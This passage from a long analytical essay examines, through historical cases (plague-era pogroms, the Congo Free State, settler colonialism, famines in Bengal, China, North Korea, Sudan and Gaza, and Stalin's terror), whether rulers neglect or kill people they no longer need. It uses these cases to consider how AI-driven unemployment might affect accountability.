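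One reason may be that people who need a lender also owe the lender money. Higher plague mortality protected Jews less in towns where the plague arrived in April, May or October. Farmers borrowed for seed and food in spring and repaid the loans around October, so killing the lender could cancel the debt. Jedwab and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, along with hostility stirred up by Easter.

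Townspeople also had different interests. In Strasbourg the city council tried to protect the Jews, who were important to the local economy as merchants and moneylenders, but guild members saw them as competitors. When opponents overthrew the council, the new government destroyed the Jewish community almost at once. In selectorate theory's terms, a new winning coalition had replaced the one to which the Jews were valuable.

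The plague made many services scarcer, whereas AI would replace people's services, so evidence about competition is more relevant. Jedwab and colleagues found that higher mortality did not protect Jews in towns near Christian financial centres such as Florence and Genoa, where other lenders could replace them. But their estimates imply that those towns hardly persecuted Jews whatever the death rate, so the result is weak evidence that replaceable people were in more danger. They cite better evidence from Becker and Pascali's study of Germany before and after the Reformation. Where Protestantism exposed Jewish moneylenders to Christian competition, persecution and antisemitic publications became more common.

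### Rubber in the Congo Free State

Demand for labour drove the violence in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. It did so even though an employer seems to lose by killing workers, whereas a debtor may gain by killing a lender. When bicycles and then cars created a market for rubber tyres, Leopold claimed the forests and their wild rubber for the state. Rubber exports rose from about a hundred tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901.

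Collecting rubber meant days of tapping vines in the forest, and hardly anyone would do it for what the state and its concession companies paid. Their agents gave each village a quota. If the village fell short, soldiers took women hostage, flogged men, burned houses or shot people. Officers who suspected soldiers of wasting ammunition demanded a severed hand for every cartridge, and some soldiers cut hands from living people to make up the number. Hunger and disease followed as villagers fled or had no time to grow food. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the decline range from around a million to ten million or more, and sleeping sickness caused part of it.

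This fits the theory of labour coercion described earlier, in which a higher price for the product makes force more profitable. The workers' value did not keep them alive, because the agents lost very little when a villager died. Agents earned commissions on the rubber they delivered and expected to go home after a few years, when the vines near their posts might be exhausted anyway. Until then, soldiers could force the next village to collect more. Being needed protects workers only if whoever controls them bears the loss when they die.

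The damage has lasted. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), the economists Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero compared places just inside and just outside the borders of two old rubber concessions. People inside are poorer, less educated and less healthy today.

If a machine had been able to collect rubber in 1895, Leopold would have had no reason to take hostages. But the Congo's history can't show how he would have treated villagers who merely lived among the vines his machines had to reach.

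### Settlers who wanted land

The historian Patrick Wolfe thought that people in that position face a different danger. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), he argued that settler colonialism "destroys to replace". In his account, settlers in countries such as Australia and the United States came mainly for land, and they tried to remove the people already living on it, as a people, to get it.

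Wolfe supported this by comparing Black and Native Americans under the same American government. White Americans wanted Black people's labour, and every child born to an enslaved woman added to her owner's wealth. They came to count anyone with a known African ancestor as Black, which enlarged the group. What they wanted from Native Americans was land, and every Native child was another person with a claim to it. Officials tended to treat people of mixed ancestry as no longer truly Native, which reduced the number of people with such a claim.

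In Wolfe's account, settlers eliminated people by killing them, but also by driving them out, breaking up their commonly owned land, and taking their children away to raise them as whites. In 1838 and 1839 American soldiers and officials forced about 16,000 Cherokees to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died. Georgia wanted their land. Many of the Cherokees were settled farmers, and they had fought the removal in court, not with weapons. In the decision model, this is the case of killing or expelling people because *L* is large and *Y* counts for nothing.

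Wolfe's critics object that he separates land from labour too neatly. Robin Kelley, in *The Rest of Us* (2017), points out that settlers in southern Africa took the land and also made Africans work on it. Being useful as workers evidently did not save Native people in California, where the state government paid militias that killed them and an 1850 law let white residents force them into unpaid work. Wolfe's idea is also hard to test, because he counts massacre, removal and assimilation as elimination, and almost any policy towards Native people could fit one of them. Disease also killed a great many people whom no settler had decided to remove.

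Northern Australia is a more precise test because the need for Aboriginal labour there fell within a few years. Cattle stations had long depended on Aboriginal stockmen. Many owners paid them mostly in food and clothing, and the stockmen's families could stay on their own country. In 1966 an industrial tribunal ruled that the stockmen should receive equal wages from the end of 1968. Owners then dismissed many of them and did more of the work with fences, helicopters and motorcycles. Whole communities had to leave the stations for camps on the edges of towns.

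Historians argue over whether wages or machines mattered more. Either way, people lost their homes when employers stopped needing them, as the argument about dependence predicts. But the Australian government did not kill them or leave them to starve. It extended unemployment benefits to many of them in the 1970s, and in 1976 it passed a law under which Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory could recover some of their land. They had been able to vote in federal elections since 1962, but were too few to decide one.

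### People whom the economy does not employ

Far larger numbers of people now live in countries where employers have no use for them. The anthropologist Tania Murray Li wrote about them in *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2010), which deals mainly with rural Asia. Plantations, mines and large farms take people's land but don't employ most of those who lose it. Li argues that many of them aren't needed even as a reserve of cheap labour, which was the reason older theories gave for capitalism keeping such people alive. They lead short and hard lives because people in power don't act to prevent it, though nobody sets out to kill them.

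This is close to what Drago and Laine fear from AI. But Li also found governments that protected people without needing their work. The Indian state of Kerala achieved high life expectancy while still poor, and in 2005 India's parliament promised every rural household up to a hundred days of paid work a year. Li traces such measures to political struggle and to alliances between poor people and others who took up their cause. In her view, people's usefulness to employers does not determine whether a state lets them die.

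South Africa has gone further with cash. About a quarter of its workforce was unemployed in 2015, even without counting people who had given up looking for work. In *Give a Man a Fish*, published that year, the anthropologist James Ferguson reported that around 30 per cent of the population received a state grant. Most of the money went to old people, disabled people and those caring for poor children. Ferguson thinks these payments reflect a new idea of what a state owes its people, in which citizens can claim a "rightful share" of the country's wealth as its owners, without having to work for it or ask for charity.

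The grants are direct evidence against the view that a state will support only people whose labour it can use. But they are small, and their rules still reflect a strong link between work and income. An able-bodied adult without a job or children could get almost nothing until 2020, when the government introduced a small emergency payment because of the pandemic. Governments had expected such people to support themselves, although there were no jobs for millions of them.

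But South Africa's rulers still depend on the people they pay. The recipients can vote, and there are enough of them to decide an election. They can also riot, and many share their grants with relatives who work. The case therefore fits selectorate theory, but it is weaker evidence about a ruler who holds no elections.

The old-age pension comes closer to that situation. South Africa began paying pensions to Black people in 1944, even though almost none of them could vote. But it paid them far less than white pensioners, and the rates became equal only in 1993, a year before the first election in which all adults could vote.

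## Judging neglect: famine and the claim that accountability prevents it

South Africa's pensions suggest that the vote can protect people whose work nobody wants. The economist Amartya Sen has made a far broader claim about famine, the accountability thesis. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) writes that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent and democratic country with a relatively free press. "Substantial" excludes food crises that kill few people. "Independent" excludes Ireland in the 1840s and India before 1947, whose people starved under governments they could not vote out. The claim also excludes elected governments that censor the newspapers. Sen doesn't claim that every dictatorship has famines.

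He relies on two mechanisms, information and incentive. Newspapers and opposition politicians report failed harvests and rising prices early, while officials who answer only to a dictator have reason to hide bad news. A government that has to win elections also has an incentive to prevent famine, because it may lose office if voters see people starving. A dictator may lack either the information or the incentive. Mao Zedong admitted after China's great famine that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below", as quoted in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003).

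Preventing a famine is usually cheap. The victims starve mainly because they can't afford food, so a government can save them by paying them to build roads. Daniel Davies (2005) estimates in *Sen on famines and democracy* that even a very bad famine threatens only about the poorest tenth of a population, who may consume 3 per cent of national income, and that restoring what they have lost would cost about half of that. Between 1979 and 1984, food production fell by 38 per cent in Zimbabwe and 17 per cent in Botswana without causing a famine, while Sudan and Ethiopia had famines with falls of only 11 or 12 per cent.

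### The people whom famine kills

Famine mostly kills people whom a ruler can do without. About 3 million people died in Bengal in 1943, when Britain ruled India and was at war with Japan. The authorities and employers supplied cheap food to workers in Calcutta's war industries, railways and public services. Farm labourers and fishermen in the villages, who were poor and easy to replace, starved in huge numbers.

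In the earlier decision model, starving people yield little to a ruler and pose little threat, since they seldom rebel. If rulers protected people only because they needed their labour and taxes, elected governments would let the starving die too. Sen's thesis is therefore a test of whether votes can protect people whose economic value doesn't. Votes don't count as dependence under the definition given at the beginning.

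### Newspapers and food relief in India

Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested both mechanisms on India's 16 main states between 1958 and 1992. They start from a model with three types of politician: altruists who always help, selfish ones who never do, and opportunists who help if it wins votes. Poor people vote for a politician who they know has helped in a disaster, because that rules out the selfish type. With some of its terms combined, the model has an opportunist add effort until

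*γσ[βp′ + (1 − β)q′]Ω = (1 − γ)w*

Here *γ* is the share of the population poor enough to need help in a disaster, *σ* is their turnout and *β* is the fraction of them whom the current disaster has hit. When the politician makes slightly more effort, *p′* is the resulting increase in the share of those hit who learn of it, and *q′* is the corresponding increase among the other poor people. Newspapers raise both. *Ω* is the value of staying in office, and *w* is how widely the incumbent's support among everyone else could vary. Anything that raises the left side produces more relief. The equation has no term for what the poor produce. But it applies only if the politician could either win or lose, since a politician who is sure of the result makes no effort.

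The evidence fits the model fairly well. When food production fell by 10 per cent, a state with median newspaper circulation handed out 1 per cent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile handed out 2.28 per cent more. The effect came from newspapers in regional languages, while those in English and Hindi made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that circulation was only a proxy for education or general progress. States with higher turnout and closer party competition also responded more strongly to bad harvests. States distributed about 15 per cent more food in election years and the years just before them. Richer states did no more than poorer ones.

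But Besley and Burgess measured relief, not deaths. They also compared more and less accountable governments within one democracy, since all 16 states held elections throughout.

### When doing nothing costs fewer votes

If a government buys grain for a starving province, food prices rise elsewhere, and if it borrows or raises taxes, other people pay. Plümper and Neumayer (2009), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, argue that any government, elected or not, may therefore lose less support by doing nothing than by providing relief.

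Suppose, with invented numbers, that if a government does nothing, everyone who is starving will vote against it, along with a tenth of the other voters, out of sympathy or fear. If the government helps, a fifth of the other voters will turn against it because their food costs more.

| Share of voters who are starving | Votes lost by doing nothing | Votes lost by helping |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 19% |
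| 20% | 28% | 16% |
| 60% | 64% | 8% |

So an elected government may neglect a small group, but not a large one. A dictator can avoid the problem by compensating the few members of the elite whom the famine affects and leaving everyone else to starve.

Plümper and Neumayer tested this claim on 130 countries between 1972 and 2000 in the 2007 version of their study. More democratic countries had fewer famine deaths. Food aid reduced deaths in both democracies and non-democracies when a large share of the population was affected, but its estimated effect was about four times as strong in democracies.

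Famines are rare, however, and the data contain only 35 with recorded deaths, so a few cases can strongly affect the results. The nine in democracies killed an average of about 43,000 people and the 26 in autocracies about 82,000. Without the deadliest famine in each group, the averages would be roughly 17,000 for democracies and 25,000 for autocracies. Those two famines were Sudan's in 1988, under a democracy, with 250,000 deaths, and Bangladesh's in 1974, under an autocracy, with 1.5 million. The North Korean famine is missing for lack of data.

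Other cross-country comparisons give mixed results. Among 102 low- and middle-income countries between 1972 and 2006, stronger political rights were again associated with fewer famine deaths. Less corruption and more effective government were also associated with fewer deaths, even among countries with the same type of regime, although data on these two factors cover only a few years. But research on whether famines happened at all, rather than how many people they killed, found no clear link with democracy. Accountability therefore seems to reduce famine deaths more reliably than it prevents famines.

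### Bihar, Malawi and Niger

India is Sen's main example, but the state of Bihar had a severe food crisis in 1966 and 1967. Registered deaths imply that up to 175,000 more people than usual died in 1967 alone, though the registers were poor and some demographers doubt that the figures prove anything. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that Bihar meets Sen's own description of famine, a sudden collapse in food consumption that is much larger for some groups than for others. In the worst areas, labourers were eating about 1,210 calories a day and farmers about 1,840.

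Politics made the crisis worse. The central government was slow to help a state government it thought incompetent, and the state's leaders refused to declare a famine before an election. They lost the election, and their successors declared a famine in April 1967. Most of the grain that reached Bihar came from the United States. The free press and the vote did bring relief, but it came late, and foreigners paid for most of it.

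Malawi had held competitive elections since 1994 and had fairly free newspapers when famine struck in 2002. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) reports death estimates ranging from a few hundred to 85,000. The government had asked donors for help as early as August 2001. But it had sold its grain reserve, partly on donors' advice and partly through corrupt deals, and donors angry about mismanagement were withholding money. In 1992, under the dictator Hastings Banda, a far worse harvest had caused no famine because donors sent nearly five times as much grain. Malawi's voters could punish their own politicians but not the donors on whom those politicians relied. If AI deprived a government of tax revenue and it had no AI companies of its own to tax, it could also come to depend on outsiders whom its voters can't punish.

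Niger's elected government did have a choice in 2005. President Mamadou Tandja denied that there was a famine and told the BBC that his people "look well-fed". Rubin, in *The Niger Famine*, blames the famine on unfavourable terms of trade, meaning that what poor people had to sell bought too little food. Tandja had won re-election the previous December, so it would be years before voters could punish him.

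Sen's defenders can reply that these famines were small or that these democracies did not work properly. The first reply has some force. Under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system used by United Nations agencies and aid groups, a famine now requires at least two deaths per 10,000 people a day. A survey of some of the worst-hit communities in Malawi found 1.9. Bihar's registered death rate in 1967 was only about 0.4 a day across the state, although an average over 50 million people hides the worst districts.

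The second reply risks making the thesis true by definition, since any democracy that had a famine would count as not functioning. Davies points out that Sen counted Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as a democracy in 1999. It is safer to treat the thesis as a strong tendency that weakens where the state is poor, the victims are few or the next election is far away.

### Hunger that never becomes a famine

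Even if Sen is right about famine, most neglect harms people more slowly. India has avoided large famines since 1947, but it still struggles to prevent chronic hunger, as Banik (2011) notes in *Poverty, Inequality, and Democracy*. Massing (2003) reports in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* that about 350 million Indians went to bed hungry in 2003 while the government held more than 50 million tonnes of surplus grain.

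Sen has said much the same. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that about 3.9 million fewer people would have died in India each year if it had had China's ordinary death rate. On that estimate, everyday neglect in India killed as many people every eight years as China's great famine did. China's unelected government had done more to provide basic health care. Voters and journalists notice a sudden disaster but overlook a child's death from diarrhoea in a village without a clinic.

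AI is more likely to cause slow neglect than sudden famine. If wages disappeared over twenty years and benefits failed to keep up with prices, newspapers might never have a sudden catastrophe to report. Sen writes that the burden of Indonesia's financial crisis in the late 1990s fell on "the unemployed or the economically redundant", who had no democracy through which to make themselves heard. But that crisis was a sharp recession, which gets attention much more easily than a gradual decline.

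### Four degrees of responsibility

The number of deaths in a famine doesn't show whether the government neglected its people. In *Famine Crimes in International Law* (2003), the lawyer David Marcus grades famines by what the government did and intended, from the fourth degree, the least blameworthy, to the first.

| Degree | The government's conduct | Neglect or active cruelty? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: incapacity | It cannot respond effectively | Neither |
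| Third: indifference | It could help but does not | Neglect |
| Second: recklessness | Its policies cause the famine, and it continues them after learning that they do | In between |
| First: intent | It uses hunger to destroy or subdue people | Active cruelty |

How a famine is classified depends on whether the state had food or could get it, when its leaders learned that people were dying, whether their own policies caused it, and whether they wanted people to go hungry. The answers may differ between regions and periods. Malawi mostly belongs in the fourth degree, although the officials who sold the grain reserve did worse than fail to cope. Niger in 2005 fits the third. The starvation of Soviet prisoners in German hands, described earlier, was at least second degree.

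Recklessness is the hardest degree to classify because the state causes the harm itself, which neglect does not require, but the harm is not its purpose. It is also the degree at which a ruler's need for people can do the most damage.

### China, where the state needed the people who starved

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural China from 1959 to 1961, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the country within a few years. The government depended on peasants for the grain that fed its cities and paid for imported machinery.

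In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the countryside on average still had enough food to prevent mass starvation. They also found that more people died in regions that produced more food per head, which was not true in other years. They attribute this to how the state collected grain. It set quotas in advance from past harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when a harvest failed.

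Suppose, with invented numbers, that two villages each need 100 tonnes of grain. One normally grows 200 tonnes and the other 110. The state wants to leave each with 110, so it sets a quota of 90 for the first and nothing for the second. The harvest then falls by 15 per cent in both, roughly as it did nationally in 1959. The less productive village has 93.5 tonnes left, while the more productive one grows 170, hands over 90 and keeps only 80. Meng and colleagues estimate that this quota system accounts for about a third to two-fifths of the famine deaths.

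Ignorance was part of the problem, because local officials reported false record harvests to please their superiors. But in July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap to Mao directly. Mao dismissed him, and the state kept taking grain and exported about 4 million tonnes that year. Sen points out that the policies stayed in place for three years with no opposition or free press to challenge them. The famine was therefore of the second degree from mid-1959 at the latest. There was also active cruelty, as officials beat and sometimes killed villagers they accused of hiding food.

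China's famine is strong evidence against the idea that rulers won't neglect people they need. The state needed the peasants' grain more urgently than it needed any particular peasant, much as rubber agents in the Congo needed rubber more than they needed the villagers who collected it. Need may have helped end the famine, since China began importing grain and demanded less from the villages in 1961, when the cities were also running short. By then, tens of millions of people may have died. A ruler with AI-run farms would have no reason to take a hungry village's harvest, but might not notice that the villagers were hungry.

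### North Korea, where factories stopped

North Korea is closer to the situation AI might create, because many of the people who starved there in the 1990s had lost their economic use. When cheap Soviet supplies ended, factories in the north-east stood idle. Their workers had no land and lived on state rations. In 1994 the government largely stopped sending grain to that region but kept favouring the army, officials and the capital.

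Floods made North Korea's food shortage worse from 1995. Estimates of the deaths range from 600,000 to 3.5 million, out of a population of about 22 million. Foreign aid was generous, eventually reaching 4 million tonnes of goods. But according to Plümper and Neumayer, much of it went to officials and soldiers, while whole regions that mattered little to the regime's survival got none. The political economists Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland report in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the government also cut its own food purchases abroad as aid arrived.

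So far this is calculated indifference. But the government also obstructed aid workers, punished people who crossed into China for food, and prohibited competitive food markets, as *Democracies and Famines* notes. In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that officials had committed crimes against humanity by "knowingly causing prolonged starvation". That moves the famine from the third degree, where it began, to the second.

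Selectorate theory explains why North Korea's ruler fed the coalition that kept him in power during the famine and let idle workers go hungry, even when foreigners offered to pay for their food. The workers' lost economic value can't be the whole explanation, because other countries closed factories in the 1990s and nobody there starved. Losing that value was dangerous in North Korea only because the workers also had no vote, no newspaper and no right to leave.

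Many North Koreans survived the famine by trading illegally, farming hillsides in secret and bribing guards at the Chinese border. A state with reliable AI surveillance and guards that took no bribes could prevent all of this, so the same indifference would kill more people.

### Sudan and Gaza

Recent famines mostly fit Sen's thesis. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), by the famine scholar Alex de Waal, compares famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression, which run from 0 to 1. Few famines occur in countries that score above their regional average. Nearly all the exceptions involve a state too weak to act or a minority that the government is targeting. Among countries that scholars have debated in connection with Sen, de Waal found only one famine with over 100,000 deaths at a score of 0.5 or more. It struck southern Sudan in 1988, when Sudan had an elected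 parliament and was fighting a civil war with southern rebels.

War is now a bigger cause of famine than failed harvests. Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been fighting since April 2023. The IPC's Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts, found famine in the Zamzam camp in Darfur in August 2024, and in other camps and the western Nuba Mountains that December. In November 2025 it confirmed famine in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli. In February 2026 the IPC warned that malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two more parts of North Darfur.

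Each side blames the other. The army-led government, which had blocked an important aid route from Chad for months, denied the famine and withdrew from the IPC in December 2024. The RSF besieged El Fasher for about 18 months before capturing it in October 2025. United Nations investigators accused both sides of using starvation as a weapon, and said in September 2025 that the RSF's conduct might amount to extermination. If the investigators are right, much of this famine is of the first degree. Neither side has to win an election, and both can pay fighters with money from gold and foreign backers.

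In August 2025 the committee found famine in Gaza, in the governorate that includes Gaza City. More than half a million people faced catastrophic hunger. Israel had let no food into Gaza between early March and mid-May. Its defence minister described blocking aid as a way to pressure Hamas, the armed group that had attacked Israel in October 2023 and still held hostages. More food arrived after a ceasefire in October 2025. In December the IPC reported that no area was still in famine, though 1.6 million people remained acutely short of food.

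Israel rejected the finding of famine as false and based on partial data. It denies any policy of starvation and blames the hunger mostly on looting by Hamas and poor distribution by the United Nations. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court had issued arrest warrants for the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly for starvation as a method of warfare. Both deny the charge, and no court has tried it. If the prosecutors are right, the hunger was of the first degree.

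Leaving aside who is responsible for hunger in Gaza, the case shows the limits of accountability. Israel has contested elections and a lively press, but Gaza's Palestinians can't vote in those elections, and Israel barred foreign reporters from entering Gaza on their own during the war. In July 2025 a poll by the Israel Democracy Institute found that 79 per cent of Jewish Israelis were not very troubled, or not troubled at all, by reports of famine in Gaza. Twenty years earlier, Scott Martens had argued in a comment on Davies's essay that if 90 per cent of people don't care that the other 10 per cent are dying, democracy puts no pressure on the government.

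Governments also try to control the evidence. De Waal writes that authorities almost everywhere obstruct or manipulate the systems that warn of famine. Funders can also shut these systems down. The World Peace Foundation reported that FEWS NET, the US-funded early-warning network, was offline in February 2025 after Washington froze foreign aid.

### Would votes still work if nobody needed the voters?

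In both models of how votes bring relief, relief depends on how many people are in need, whether they vote and whether they find out what the government did, not on their economic value. AI that put most people out of work would turn the needy from a small minority into a majority, as in the last row of the table of votes lost. If AI also made the country richer, relief would take a smaller share of its income. A government that could really lose an election would therefore probably keep its jobless citizens fed.

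Nobody has seen whether accountability protects people their rulers don't need, because every democracy so far has needed most of its voters to work and pay taxes. The closest case is India's landless labourers. They paid little tax and were individually easy to replace, yet state governments sent more food where these labourers voted and had newspapers in their own language.

But an election removes a ruler only if people carry out the result. Officials have to count the votes honestly, judges have to uphold the count, and soldiers have to refuse to keep the loser in office. A country could automate its farms and offices without weakening any of this, even if many people lost their jobs. Automating its army, police and electoral administration is far more dangerous, because a defeated president might then need nobody's consent to stay in office, unless the machines refused.

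The people who own the AI would also have a motive to limit the vote, since they would be paying for everyone else. Tilly argues that rulers granted political rights when they needed soldiers and taxes. People who already have the vote might keep it through law and habit, but those under dictatorships would have much less to bargain with.

The press could weaken before elections do. India's regional newspapers needed readers who could buy them, and people without incomes attract few advertisers. A ruler might need journalists less than Mao did, because AI could detect hunger from market prices and clinic records. That would help a ruler who wanted to prevent a famine, but it would put no pressure on one who didn't care, so voters would still need a source of information that the government didn't control.

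Even a working democracy would give little protection to foreigners, people under occupation or a minority that other voters disliked. It also would not reliably prevent the slow decline of clinics and benefits, which kills more people than famine does in an ordinary decade and rarely decides an election.

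## Judging active cruelty when subjects pose no threat

Rulers can close a clinic without wishing its patients harm, but they need a motive to kill or torture people. If that motive is usually fear, a ruler whom nobody can overthrow has little reason to be cruel, though being safe from revolt won't stop rulers who kill out of hatred or conviction.

Instrumental repression is violence a state uses as a means, usually to remove a threat or extract something. Expressive violence is violence people value for itself, as revenge, humiliation, punishment or display. Ideological violence is violence that a doctrine presents as necessary or right, even against people who threaten nobody. A single killing can be all three if a minister orders it out of fear and justifies it by a doctrine, and the guard who carries it out enjoys it.

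### Telling the motives apart

An outsider can't see motives, but can often see the following.

| Sign | Instrumental | Expressive | Ideological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the victims are | People who could do harm or who have something the state wants | People who have insulted or defied the ruler, or whoever is at hand | Whole categories, often including children |
| What happens when the threat falls | Violence falls too | Violence lasts as long as the anger or the enjoyment | Violence continues and may move to new categories |
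| What it costs the state | Less than the state expects to gain | Often more than it brings in | Often more than it brings in |
| Whether the state hides it | It displays violence to deter people and hides it to avoid outrage | Somebody has to see it, if only the victim and the guards | It hides the violence if the public doesn't share the doctrine |

Each sign can mislead. A frightened ruler who can't tell friends from enemies also attacks whole categories of people, and a ruler who miscalculates suffers heavy losses whatever the motive. Public display of violence is the weakest sign, because a public hanging deters people as well as satisfying those who wanted revenge. The most useful sign here is whether violence falls when the threat falls, since AI would change the threat.

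The New York riots of 1863 give an example of expressive violence. Crowds angry about conscription hanged Black residents from street lamps. In *Micro and Macro Sociological Causes of Violent Atrocities*, the sociologist Randall Collins writes that soldiers fired artillery at the crowd and cut the bodies down, but when the soldiers moved on, the crowd came back and hung them up again. The rioters risked being shot to put the bodies back on display, even though the dead threatened nobody.

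### Repression follows dissent

Most of the statistical evidence concerns instrumental repression. Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) reviewed about forty years of research and found that every statistical study of the question showed governments repressing more when people challenge them. Davenport called this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness". Political scientists still treat it as one of their most consistent findings, according to *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* (2023).

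Governments sometimes repress people before anyone protests, so repression might continue even if AI made rebellion hopeless and people stopped rebelling. Davenport (2015), in *Licensing Repression*, gives the example of the American campaign against communists from the 1930s to the 1960s. The government repressed them severely even though, by most accounts, they did little.

Preventive repression also makes the statistics hard to interpret, because people who expect to be beaten stay home. In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad used rainfall to isolate the effect of protest on repression in African provinces and American states, since rain keeps protesters indoors regardless of what the government does. With this method, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A country can therefore be quiet because the police arrest people in advance,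 and a ruler with AI surveillance might face no protests and still imprison many people.

Repression might persist for two other reasons. First, *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* argues that how threatening a group seems depends on which other groups are around it. If so, a government that had eliminated its armed rebels might start to worry about students. Second, repression can continue out of habit. Davenport found that repression sometimes reduces dissent, sometimes increases it and sometimes does neither, yet governments keep using it. He notes that after the attacks of September 2001, American officials built their response into laws and agency routines, which can outlast the fear that produced them.

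None of these studies includes a ruler whom nobody could overthrow, so any prediction about one goes beyond the data. The prediction also depends on what makes the ruler safe. A ruler who is safe because the police catch every opponent has to go on catching them, and so keeps the instrumental motive. That motive disappears only if opponents could do no damage even when free, because the ruler can then ignore them. AI could provide either kind of safety, but the surveillance that governments have bought so far provides the first.

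### Arendt on terror without opponents

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, thought that the worst terror begins when opposition ends. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she writes that a totalitarian regime first hunts its real enemies, as any dictatorship does. She dates the end of this stage to about 1930 in the Soviet Union and 1935 in Germany. The regime then turns on what she calls "objective enemies", people whom its doctrine defines as enemies regardless of what they think or do, so its police don't need to suspect them of plotting.

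Arendt also explains why the terror would not stop by itself. The Nazis believed that nature eliminates the unfit, and the Bolsheviks believed that history abolishes dying classes. These laws don't expire, so rulers who see themselves as carrying them out have to keep finding new people or classes to eliminate. Soviet terror moved from the old upper classes to the kulaks, or better-off peasants, and then to Soviet Poles and other nationalities. In *Ideology and Terror*, a chapter she added later, Arendt writes that terror of this kind "rules supreme when nobody any longer stands in its way". She expected the killing to continue even if such a regime ruled all of humanity.

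If Arendt is right, AI that ended all opposition could make a totalitarian ruler more murderous. But her theory covers only regimes that claim to be carrying out a law of history, and most dictators, including the sultans of Oman and the presidents of Equatorial Guinea, have made no such claim.

### Stalin's terror of 1937 and 1938

By 1937 Stalin had defeated all his rivals, and no organised opposition remained in the Soviet Union. The political police recorded 1,118 executions in 1936, 353,074 in 1937, 328,618 in 1938 and 2,552 in 1939.

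The best-known victims were old Bolsheviks and generals, but most were ordinary people. In July 1937 the police, the NKVD, received an order to act against former kulaks, criminals, priests and other "anti-Soviet elements". It gave each region one quota of people to shoot and another of people to send to camps. Moscow judged the police on whether they fulfilled these quotas, as it judged factory managers on output, according to VoxEU's *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*. The first quotas totalled about 76,000 executions. Local officials asked for more, and the police eventually shot around 387,000 people under this order. In a separate operation against supposed Polish spies, they shot about 111,000.

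Most of the evidence suggests that Stalin's Great Terror was not ordinary instrumental repression. The police chose victims by category, and executions rose more than 300-fold in 1937 and fell by 99 per cent in 1939, while the opposition hardly changed. Leader Maynard (2022) points out in *Ideology and Mass Killing* that the purge of the Red Army left it desperately weak when Germany invaded four years later. The state also shot hundreds of thousands of people whom it could have put to work in camps. It tried a few famous defendants in public but shot the rest in secret, and officials told many families that their relatives were serving ten years without the right to send letters.

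Yet Stalin may have believed he was defending himself. He expected war with Germany and Japan and feared that hidden enemies would help the invaders. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still maintained in old age that the terror was why the country had no fifth column during the war. Macmillan's *Stalinist Terror and the Great Purges* reports that most historians think the victims posed no threat, but that some argue Stalin's fears, though exaggerated, were genuine and shared by many others.

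Leader Maynard builds a general theory on this point. He argues that leaders who order mass killings rarely abandon ordinary aims for utopian ones. They want security, as every government does, but their ideology shapes whom they consider dangerous. He identifies six ideas that make mass killing seem justified:

- the victims are a threat
- they are guilty of serious crimes
- they do not belong to the same community as everyone else
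- killing them is brave and dutiful
- it will bring great benefits later
- there is no real alternative

In Leader Maynard's account, the Ottoman government feared in 1915 that Armenians would side with Russia. Other empires had similar fears about their minorities but did not try to annihilate them. Such fear alone therefore can't explain the genocide, and neither can ideology without the war.

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, need no doctrine to explain why Stalin killed harmless people. They argue that a dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of a suspect group are real enemies, that each enemy left free does 200 units of damage, and that killing anyone costs the dictator 1 unit. Leaving a member of the group free then costs him, on average,

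*0.01 × 200 = 2 units*

That is more than the cost of killing, so he kills the whole group, although 99 per cent of its members are innocent. Suppose better surveillance clears most of the group, and only one in a thousand of those cleared is an enemy. Leaving one of them free costs him 0.2 units on average, so he spares them. But if AI also reduced the cost of killing to 0.1 units, he would kill them too.

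This model fits the behaviour of Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, who told his officers that shooting an extra thousand people would be no big deal. It explains less well why the police so often sought out people with Polish or German ancestry, because ancestry only counts as information to a ruler who already believes something about those groups.

How the terror ended helps to distinguish between the explanations for it. Stalin stopped the mass operations by decree in November 1938, when war was closer than it had been a year earlier. This counts against the view that fear of war drove them, unless he thought they had achieved their purpose, and against Arendt's expectation that the terror would not end. The Soviet Union went on to deport whole nationalities, but it never again shot people on this scale. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors kept the same party and doctrine but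 released most political prisoners within a few years. Arendt later accepted that the country was no longer totalitarian in the strict sense. The German historian Jörg Baberowski concludes from the archives that Stalin himself drove the killing, and that communism gave him a justification for mass murder but did not require it.

AI could save lives by showing the ruler which people were harmless if poor information caused the killing, but if the ruler's beliefs caused it, better information might only make the victims easier to find. For example, AI could identify everyone with a Polish grandmother almost perfectly, but that would not protect them from a ruler who was certain they were spies.

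### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, won Cambodia's civil war in April 1975 and forced city residents to march into the countryside to grow rice. At least 1.5 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died in less than four years, according to E-International Relations' *The Cambodian Genocide*. Perhaps half of them died by violence and the rest from hunger, overwork and disease.

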